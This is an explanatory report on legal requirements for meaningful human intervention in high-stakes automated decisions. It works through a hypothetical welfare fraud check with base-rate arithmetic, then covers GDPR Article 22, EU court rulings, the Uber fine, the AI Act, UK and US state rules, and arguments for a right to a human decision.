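# Human Intervention in High-Stakes Automated Decisions: Legal Requirements, Discrimination and Poor Data

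## How automated decisions about people are made, and where a person can step in

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely settles, from data. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to check who qualifies for benefits. Some systems use machine learning to derive rules from past cases, while others only apply rules that people wrote in advance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

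People let software pick their route to work or their next song without coming to harm, as Barot (2024) notes for the French data protection authority in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*. A decision is high-stakes when it changes a person's legal position, or affects their income, liberty, health, housing or work to a similar degree. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives two examples of effects that are as serious but not legal: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Many legislatures require that a person be able to step in on high-stakes decisions.

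### A welfare agency's fraud check

A hypothetical welfare agency pays 100,000 claimants, suspects that it is overpaying some of them, and sets up a computer system to find them. Amsterdam and Rotterdam both built systems of this kind.

The system starts from records such as addresses, household members, declared income, savings and earlier claims. In 2023, Amsterdam tried out a tool called Smart Check on new welfare applications. It took addresses and housing situations from the population register, and assets, income and past benefits from the welfare department's files. The city lists these data in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public catalogue of official algorithms.

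Staff then turn the records into variables, such as the number of times a claimant has moved in two years, or the gap between the income a claimant declares and the income an employer reports. Amsterdam used 15 variables. Rotterdam's model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined both cities' systems. However, the city states in its Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, that the model did not process age.

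Discrimination can enter through the variables. If the agency added points for foreign nationality, that would be direct discrimination, which means treating people worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without justification. (US lawyers call the two disparate treatment and disparate impact.) The agency might leave out ethnicity but use postcodes, which become a proxy (a stand-in) for ethnicity where people of one ethnic group live close together. Lighthouse Reports found in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the city's designers kept gender, racial background and other protected characteristics out of their 15 variables, but knew that some of the 15 might work as proxies.

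A model combines the variables into a score for each case. It learns to do this from past cases, each with a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict. The label may differ from what the agency cares about, since the agency wants to know who is overpaid but has records only of what investigators concluded about the people they chose to investigate. Rotterdam rebuilt its model every year on such records and gave each recipient a score between 0, a high chance that the benefit was lawful, and 1, a high chance that it was not. Amsterdam also trained its model on past investigations, with "investigation-worthy" as the label, and admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreign applicants, the model could learn the same bias.

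The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the cut-off at which it triggers an action. Amsterdam set its threshold at 0.56, while Rotterdam ranked every recipient and set its cut-off at the top 10 percent. Choosing a threshold is as much a policy decision as a statistical one, because a lower threshold finds more overpaid claimants but also troubles more people who have done nothing wrong.

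Above the threshold, the agency acts, for example by stopping a payment, demanding documents or opening an investigation. An investigation is itself a burden. Investigators in Amsterdam could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and Lighthouse Reports describes being investigated as stressful and sometimes traumatising. The invented agency suspends the payment when a case is flagged. The person the decision is about (the affected person) can then appeal.

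Suppose that 1 percent of the 100,000 claimants are overpaid, and that the system flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. The 1 percent is the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being looked for. The 5 percent is the false positive rate, the share of people without the trait whom the system flags.

| | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
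| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people flagged, 900 are overpaid. The system's precision, the share of flagged people who do have the trait, is 900 ÷ 5,850, or about 15 percent. An official can correctly report that the system wrongly flags only 5 percent of claimants who are not overpaid, while a critic can correctly complain that 85 percent of its flags are wrong.

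The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. There are 99 blameless claimants for every overpaid one, so even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than right ones. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, precision is *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If *b* were one half and the error rates stayed the same, the system would make 45,000 right flags and 2,500 wrong ones, a precision of about 95 percent. Agencies can easily overestimate precision by relying on the cases they have on file, because those are the suspicious ones. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while the city's staff had been flagging around 7 percent of the population. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch helps explain why the city's threshold was too low in the live trial, where the model mainly increased the number of investigations.

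With a higher threshold, the agency would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more overpaid claimants. Suppose the change lowered the false positive rate to 1 percent and the detection rate to 60 percent. The agency would then make 600 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so precision would rise to about 38 percent, but it would miss 400 overpaid claimants instead of 100. Later sections use the original example, with 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones.

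### Where a person can act

People can first step in before the system has scored anyone. Designers and managers choose the records, variables, label and threshold, and they can also decide not to build the system. Each of these choices applies to all 100,000 claimants. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that human oversight does not replace sound design, and that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm. By that standard, the invented agency should never let its flags stop payments directly, though 15 percent precision might be tolerable if a flag led only to a friendly phone call.

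The second chance to step in is when each case is approved. A reviewer, the person who checks a system's output before or after it takes effect, could look at every flag before the agency suspends a payment. Departing from the system's output is called an override. At twenty minutes a file, reviewing 5,850 flags takes 1,950 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year, and twenty minutes is not long to check someone's bank statements. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift and, for decisions with legal effects, a second person who checks independently. Reviewers of flagged cases can correct the 4,950 wrong flags, but they cannot find the 100 cases the system missed, because they never see those files.

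A decision is solely automated when no person has a real influence on the outcome, as when an agency's system suspends payments by itself. If an officer reads the file, forms a view and can refuse, the system has only recommended. The officer who clicks "approve" 5,850 times falls between the two. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", in which the organisation includes humans only as a rubber stamp. Rijo notes that European data protection authorities took a similar line in their 2017 guidelines, writing that human involvement must be "not a token review". Lawyers and regulators therefore speak of meaningful human intervention, which is involvement by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Even a reviewer with all four may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard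 for evidence against it.

It can be hard to say which step is "the decision". Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe processes with several stages, some manual and some automated, each of which may affect people in its own way. In Amsterdam, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated, and a third, from a different department, decided on the benefit. The city concluded in the Algorithm Register that there was "no automated decision-making". That fairly describes the final decision on the benefit, but the score determined which applications went to the enforcement department, unless a caseworker sent one there separately, and the investigation that could follow was a burden whatever its result. The computer played an even larger part in the selection in Rotterdam, where the city invited the highest scorers to interviews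 and an income consultant then decided on the benefit.

Another possibility is to let the system handle ordinary cases and have a person watch for exceptions. Some claimants do not fit a welfare agency's categories, such as one whose income records conflict with what she declared or one who describes a hardship that no document proves. The EDPS gives both as examples of cases that a welfare system should hand to a human operator. Designers need to build a mechanism for this handover, because without one a system may register high uncertainty and carry on regardless. Operators also need some power over the whole system. If the number of flags suddenly tripled after a software update, checking them one at a time would be a poor response. The EDPS wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt everything without fear of reprisal.

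After the suspension, the claimant can appeal. A person then hears the claimant's side, perhaps for the first time, and can see a document that was never in the records. But the claimant has to start the appeal. People do not always know that a computer was involved in the decision, and some will lack the time or confidence to object. If one in ten of the 4,950 wrongly flagged claimants appealed and all of those appeals succeeded, the agency would correct 495 mistakes and leave 4,455 uncorrected.

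Finally, an auditor can examine the whole table above, which reviewers of single files never see, and check how many flags were wrong, how often reviewers overrode the system, and whether one group bears most of the errors. The EDPS suggests recording every override and regularly sampling decisions, for instance 10 percent of them, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes included. The favourable ones matter because they include the 100 missed cases, and a 10 percent sample of the 94,150 unflagged claimants would contain about ten of these. Audits come too late for the people in the sample unless the agency goes back and corrects their cases, but they are the most likely way to discover that the threshold is wrong.

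### Where the legal idea comes from

The idea that the law should keep a person in such decisions began in France. In 1976 the government proposed to forbid any judicial or administrative decision that assessed human behaviour solely by automated data processing, and to give everyone a right to know and contest the data and logic behind a result that harmed them. According to Celeste and De Gregorio's *Digital Humanism*, a Senate committee wanted in 1977 to keep court judgments "certainly fallible, but essentially human". The 1978 law therefore barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile at all, while public bodies and private firms could use such a profile but not as their only basis. No other European country had such a rule when the European Commission proposed one for all member states in 1990, out of concern that powerful institutions would judge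 people by their "data shadow" and leave them no say. In 1992 the Commission added that "human judgement must have its place", giving the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on a computerised psychological test (quoted in Mendoza and Bygrave, *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, 2017). The Data Protection Directive of 1995 made the idea a right in its Article 15. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, carries it forward by limiting significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing.

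### The four views

People still disagree about whether high-stakes automated decisions need a human. Some hold that an agency owes claimants a human decision however accurate the machine is. Others want a person involved because people can catch discrimination and bad data. Opponents argue that human judgement makes the decisions worse, or that human review makes a faulty system look safe because someone signs its output. Much of the disagreement is about whether reviewers catch a system's errors and whether more capable systems remove the need for reviewers.

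## What the law requires of human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts organisations from making important decisions about people by computer alone. The United Kingdom had the same rule until February 2026, when it began to allow most such decisions as long as the affected person can ask a human to review them. The United States has no general rule of this kind, but individual states have written their own, some covering the whole economy and others only health insurers.

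### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that are based "solely" on automated processing and affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. If the hypothetical welfare agency only phoned the people it flagged, the effect would probably be too small to count, but a system that suspended their payments by itself would meet every condition.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank that scores loan applications would probably rely on the contract. A welfare agency would need a law authorising the automation, because it has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money to pay their rent can hardly refuse consent freely.

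An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must give the affected person at least human intervention, a chance to put their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, lists human intervention among them. Organisations may use health, ethnicity and other sensitive data (the "special categories") in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards.

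Human intervention therefore has two different roles under Article 22. If a person really decides the case before the decision takes effect, the Article does not apply. Human review after an automated decision is a condition of using the contract or consent exception. An organisation that involves a person only at that later stage is still covered by Article 22 and needs one of the exceptions.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people have to claim. Its wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, suggests the second. However, Rijo notes that Europe's data protection authorities read it in their 2017 guidelines as a ban, which binds the organisation even if nobody complains. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the invented agency could lawfully leave wrongly flagged claimants who never objected with a decision that no human had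 made.

### What counts as meaningful

Article 22 does not apply when a human really makes the decision, so organisations have a reason to add a person for appearances. The authorities anticipated this in the same guidelines, writing that an organisation cannot avoid the Article "by fabricating human involvement". They expect a reviewer to have authority and competence, and to consider all the relevant data.

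The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft for organisations that design or carry out reviews, turns this into practical questions. Do reviewers have more information than the algorithm? Can they correct or disregard its data? Is it clear on what grounds they may overrule it? The authority warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot decide which facts matter. On this reading, a welfare officer's review may fall short if she sees only the score and the records that produced it, even if she may legally refuse to suspend the payment. She could not discover, for example, that a claimant changed address twice because he was nursing his mother.

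In most of the authority's examples, the human has information that the system lacks or understands what a piece of data means. An algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, while a person sees that somebody misplaced a comma. Software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. An address field is empty, and a reviewer understands that the person's address is protected.

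An organisation can make it hard for reviewers to use the information they have. The authority describes an insurance intermediary that instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even competent, well-informed reviewers are then not free to reach the right answer. The authority also imagines a recruiter who leaves an interview thinking that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, and then learns that an algorithm has given the candidate's cover letter a 9. Because she can't express her impression as neatly as a number, she may begin to doubt it. The draft therefore covers the reviewer's training and workload, the timing of the review and the order in which a screen shows data.

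The authority does not claim that human review always improves the outcome. It notes that reviewers have their own biases, and that removing these may sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm. It also warns that a perfectly organised review can distract from the larger problem that the decision may be unethical however the organisation makes it.

The draft leaves open how much review is enough. It sets no minimum time per case or expected override rate, and the authority says the draft is not a checklist. That is reasonable, since a reviewer who never overrides a very accurate system may be doing the job well. But it means a company often can't be sure its review is adequate until a regulator or court has looked at it.

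### Scores and explanations: two rulings

In many industries, one company calculates a score and another acts on it. If only the second company's action counted as a "decision", the first could avoid Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau (C-634/21).

A lender refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described the method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges worried that otherwise the applicant could not find out how SCHUFA had reached the score,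 because the lender did not know and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her if it had not "decided" anything.

The ruling makes it harder to prove that a decision was human by pointing to a person at the end of the process. A loan officer may sign every refusal, but if she nearly always refuses when the score is low, the decisive step happened at the credit bureau. The judgment concerned contracts, but its reasoning could also apply to a public agency whose caseworkers rely heavily on a risk score. A court would still have to find that being selected for investigation affects people significantly enough for the rule to apply. The Court did not set a percentage above which reliance on a score counts as strong.

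People also need to know how a decision was made before they can contest it. The GDPR requires organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court interpreted this requirement in February 2025 (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data.

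Giving her a complicated formula would not have been enough, because she could not have understood it. The Court suggested that an organisation could instead explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A welfare claimant might learn, for example, that the system would not have flagged her if her employer had reported the same income as she did, and would then know which record to check. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling within three months and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a compliant explanation.

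### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. It was also the second-largest GDPR fine of any kind, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began in France in 2020, when the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

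The Dutch authority examined the period from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. The systems also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and according to the authority some of these blocks were permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while blocked. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French data protection authority, which worked on the case, Article 22 applied because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

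Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The case covers five years and includes the fraud suspensions, so it is unfair to the authority to divide the fine by those 126 drivers, which would give more than €6.5 million each. The authority says it based the fine on a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover.

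These objections matter to different parts of the legal test. If people really did review the permanent deactivations, those decisions were not solely automated. For the temporary blocks, the question is whether a short suspension affects a driver "significantly". Drivers' ability to dispute a block afterwards helps Uber less, because a later review does not make the original decision human. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, records that Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, and that no court has yet given a final judgment.

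The Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. In these yearly actions, national authorities look into the same subject in parallel. Job applicants are an obvious group to protect, because they rarely find out when software has rejected them.

### The AI Act: oversight of the system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring and dismissing workers, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Software that only applies rules written by people is generally not AI under the Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR still covers it.

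Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output in any particular case, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it with a button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

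None of this requires a person to decide each case. An employer could satisfy Article 14 with one trained supervisor who watches the system and can halt it, while the system rejects thousands of applicants. Those rejections would still have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. If a manager carefully decides every case, Article 22 may not apply, but the company must still use a system that meets the AI Act's standards.

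Article 10 covers the data used to build and test a system. Developers must document where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them and what they assumed the data would measure, and they must look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the organisation will use the system, and "to the best extent possible" free of errors and complete. A developer who trained a welfare model on past investigations would have to ask whether its labels show who was overpaid. But a well-built model can still receive a wrong income figure for one claimant. Article 10 does not cover that error, but the GDPR requires accurate data and lets people have their records corrected.

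These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) dates to 29 June 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for jobs, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) had reported both dates in April as the shared position of Parliament and member states. Until December 2027, a European who loses a job or a benefit through an automated decision must rely mainly on the GDPR.

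### The proposal to reword Article 22

The GDPR's own rule may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package that would amend several digital laws. Its version of Article 22 replaced the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which organisations may make them. The conditions were still contract, law and consent, so the change might look stylistic.

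The larger change was to the contract exception. Under the 2017 guidelines, an organisation that could reach the same goal by less intrusive means cannot call automation "necessary", which leaves a bank open to the objection that a loan officer could do the job. The Commission's text would make the exception available "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", so a bank would no longer have to explain why it doesn't use a loan officer. Under the accompanying recital, an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one, but it would compare them only with each other. Supporters can argue that the guidelines make the exception nearly useless, because people could make almost any decision if the organisation hired enough of them. Applicants would also keep the right to human intervention after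 an automated decision.

Member states first rejected the Commission's change. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a February 2026 draft in which the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, deleted it. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion and called Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

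In May, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), prepared under Cyprus's presidency, restored the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported that the right had returned in the recital. But the draft appears to have kept the Commission's point about contracts, since the recital still included the statement that an organisation may automate a decision even though a human could make it. If so, the governments were willing to change the substance of the law while keeping its existing wording.

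The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists changes on personal data, AI training and cookies, and the Society for Computers & Law adds breach notices and information duties. Neither summary mentions automated decisions, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived. The European Parliament had not adopted a position by then. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) cites an assessment by the privacy group noyb that most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the present law, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Parliament, Council and Commission must still agree on a common text, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

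Another part of the package could affect how people discover automated decisions. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who use their right of access to personal data for purposes other than protecting that data. The Council's May draft limited this to requests that the organisation can show were made with abusive intent. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group, helped the Uber drivers request data about the decisions that affected their work, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The group is now preparing a class action for compensation. Under the Commission's broader wording, a company might have argued that drivers who collect evidence for a lawsuit are not protecting their data.

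### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Article 22A keeps the concept of a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect and defines a decision as "solely" automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This puts into statute what EU law has left to guidelines. But the Act does not specify how much authority, information or time the human needs.

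The larger change is that Article 22B by default lets an organisation make solely automated decisions without relying on a contract, a law or consent, unless it uses special category data. If it does use such data, it needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

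A British version of the invented agency would need much the same safeguards as one in the EU, but Article 22B would not require a special statute before its system could suspend payments. That would change if the records contained claimants' medical conditions. Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they can tighten or loosen the test without a new Act of Parliament.

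### US states

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about finance, housing, education, work or health care. They apply to larger businesses and not to public agencies, so they would not cover the invented agency.

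The Californian definition of human involvement is the most exact of the three. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business is using automated decisionmaking technology. It must then notify people before using it, explain on request how the system reached its output about them, and in most cases let them opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Further exceptions cover some decisions about hiring and allocating work.

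California's legislators have also tried to regulate dismissals directly. SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required a human reviewer whenever an employer relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. Legislators took up the subject again in 2026 with SB 947. The privacy rules apply in addition to any employment law requirements.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, concentrated on discrimination. It also gave people who received an unfavourable decision about matters such as work, credit or housing the right to learn the main reasons, correct wrong personal data, and appeal, with a human reviewing the case if technically feasible. The right to correct data is useful because a reviewer who looks at the same wrong record will often reach the same wrong result. The legislature postponed the Act before it took effect and reopened the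 subject in 2026 with SB 26-189.

Several states have gone further for health insurance. A California law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires any AI tool to take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent judgement. Texas forbids the companies that review treatment requests from using automated systems to make an adverse decision, even in part.

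These insurance laws come closer than Article 22 to a real ban on machine refusals, because an insurer can't avoid them by obtaining the patient's consent. They also specify the reviewer's profession, which partly settles the question of competence. However, they mostly cover refusals, so an insurer may still let software approve treatment. This is sensible if the purpose is to protect patients from wrongful denials, but it gives reviewers no reason to look at approvals. The laws also don't ensure that reviewers have enough time. A physician who must sign hundreds of refusals a day meets the licence requirement but may have no more real influence than the officer who clicks "approve".

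### One dismissal under three sets of rules

Suppose a delivery app employs couriers in Lyon, Leeds and Los Angeles. In each city, tall buildings disturb a courier's location signal, and the app's software wrongly flags him for faking deliveries and closes his account. Nobody reviews the case before he loses his income.

In Lyon the company has broken Article 22 unless an exception applies. It could argue that it needs the automation to perform its contract with the courier, but regulators would reply that a manager could have checked the data. The courier's consent would hardly be credible, because he would lose his work by refusing. The decision would be unlawful even if he had cheated, and offering him a review afterwards would not make it lawful. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further and requires a human to make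 any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. That requirement would remain even if the Commission's wording of Article 22 became law.

In Leeds, the company may let the software close the account as long as the software does not use health or other special category data. The company must inform the courier, listen to him and give him a human review if he asks. If the reviewer understands how buildings affect location signals, the courier will probably get his account back, but only after a period without pay. If he doesn't ask for a review, he may stay dismissed.

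In Los Angeles, the privacy rules impose no such duties until January 2027. From then, the company must notify the courier in advance and either let him opt out or allow him to appeal to a human. The appeal would put him in much the same position as the courier in Leeds. The opt-out would protect him better, but only if he understood the notice and opted out before anything went wrong.

| | EU | UK | California (privacy rules, from 2027) |
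|---|---|---|---|
| May software alone close the account? | Only under an exception, and platform workers must have a human decision | Yes, unless it uses special category data without meeting extra conditions | Yes, with notice and either an opt-out or a human appeal |
| What can the courier do afterwards? | Challenge the dismissal as unlawful | Obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Appeal to a human if the company chose that route, and ask how the system reached its output |
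| Does a manager's unread click count as human involvement? | No | Probably not | No |

The results differ less if a person takes part before the account closes. Suppose a manager in each city receives the software's recommendation and approves it in five seconds without opening the file. EU regulators would call that a token gesture, and it would not count as human involvement under the Californian rules because the manager did not analyse anything. A British court would probably agree, though courts have had little time to interpret the new Articles.

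Suppose that she spends twenty minutes on the file and has the power to refuse, but still gets it wrong because she knows nothing about location signals. In all three places there is a good argument that the decision is no longer solely automated. The courier then loses the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision that come with an automated decision, although he keeps his general rights to see and correct his data and any protection employment law gives him. If the software had dismissed him by itself, he could have insisted in Leeds that someone look again, so a careful but mistaken human review can leave him with a weaker right of appeal than no human review at all.

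## The view that people are owed a human decision, however accurate the machine

The courier in the last example had an obvious complaint because the software was wrong about him. Some lawyers and philosophers think he would have a complaint even if the software were almost always right. On this view, someone with something serious at stake is owed a human decision, much as a defendant is owed a trial even when the police have clearly caught the right person.

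To test the view, suppose that the invented welfare agency buys a far better system. The new system finds 990 of the 1,000 overpaid claimants and wrongly flags only 10 of the other 99,000. It makes 20 mistakes, while the agency's best officers would make 200. If an argument for human decisions no longer holds for this agency, it was an argument about accuracy, and evidence about errors can settle it.

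Many governments have endorsed some version of this view. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those whose AI guidelines call for humans to be able to review important decisions. There is less agreement on why people should be owed a human decision. Shany (2023) asks whether the justifications offered so far fit the pattern by which earlier human rights were recognized. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) concludes that none of the justifications it considers supports a general right.

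### A hearing before someone who can change their mind

Most lawyers would probably begin with the hearing. Their argument runs:

1. An institution that is about to do something serious to a person must let her put her case.
2. She can put her case only to someone who understands her reasons and may change their mind because of them.
3. A machine can process her words but cannot do this.
4. So a human being must hear her.

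A hearing is appealing partly because the claimant knows things that the records leave out. This reason is weaker if the machine is excellent and lets her submit new documents, but there is still an argument about respect. Huq discusses two legal scholars who make it. Jerry Mashaw wrote that people need to explain and justify what they do, and that losing the opportunity "denies our self-worth". T.R.S. Allan tied participation to political authority, arguing that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because it treats them as responsible equals.

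Opponents can argue that a machine is able to respond to reasons. Nevada's unemployment agency planned a tool that would read the evidence and the transcript of a claimant's hearing, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If the tool would have made a different recommendation had the claimant said something else, it has in some sense responded to her. Whether it understood her is a harder question. Defenders can avoid it by arguing that a hearing is a relationship between people, and that the claimant wants acknowledgement from a member of the community that governs her. But that argument requires someone to listen even when nothing she says could improve the decision.

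Huq doubts that the law values participation of this kind. Criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers, and legislatures change people's rights without hearing them individually. He suspects that the demand for a human listener is "little more than an aesthetic preference". His lawyer example is weaker than it looks, because a lawyer speaks for the defendant but a human judge still listens. Huq admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to Allan if the claim is simply that a state needs citizens' personal participation to be legitimate, but he doesn't find that claim compelling. More data about error rates would not narrow their disagreement.

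### Individual justice

A score shows the agency how people with similar records turned out. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the ideal that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison with earlier cases or generalisation from them. Many critics of algorithms rely on this ideal without saying so. A statistical model can only compare and generalise, and Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve the ideal. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms used by courts get their authority from facts about populations, while the law is committed to judging the individual.

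A claimant's savings may exceed the limit only because an insurer has paid the cost of her brother's funeral into her account. The system counts her as having too much money, but an official could ask what the money is for and whether it is really hers. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, give the example of a teacher who finds out that a failing student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. They call this empathy and think machines lack it.

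The agency could add a variable for funeral payments, but the next claimant will have some other circumstance that nobody foresaw. However many variables the designers add, the model will still compare her with a group, though a smaller one. But people generalise too. An official who believes the funeral story probably does so because such stories have usually turned out to be true. Huq adds that a designer can let an algorithm consider all the relevant information reasonably available. The human advantage must therefore be the ability to see that a rule does not serve its purpose in this case and to decide that a fact nobody listed in advance should count.

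Sometimes the law forbids that kind of judgement. Huq contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with a duty to "drive reasonably". He argues that if a statute fixes the facts that determine who gets a benefit, a claimant gains nothing by pointing to other facts. This is a good reply when the rule is as clear as a speed limit, but it is less convincing for a word such as "savings", which someone has to interpret before deciding whether the funeral money counts.

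Another version of the argument concerns decisions based on statistical evidence. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90 percent of the time. Its owner, who is away, can reasonably bet that it is blue now, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen had been green, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would have made the same bet. An agency that penalises a claimant because 99 percent of people with her records were overpaid is like the owner, because it would have penalised her even if she were in the other 1 percent.

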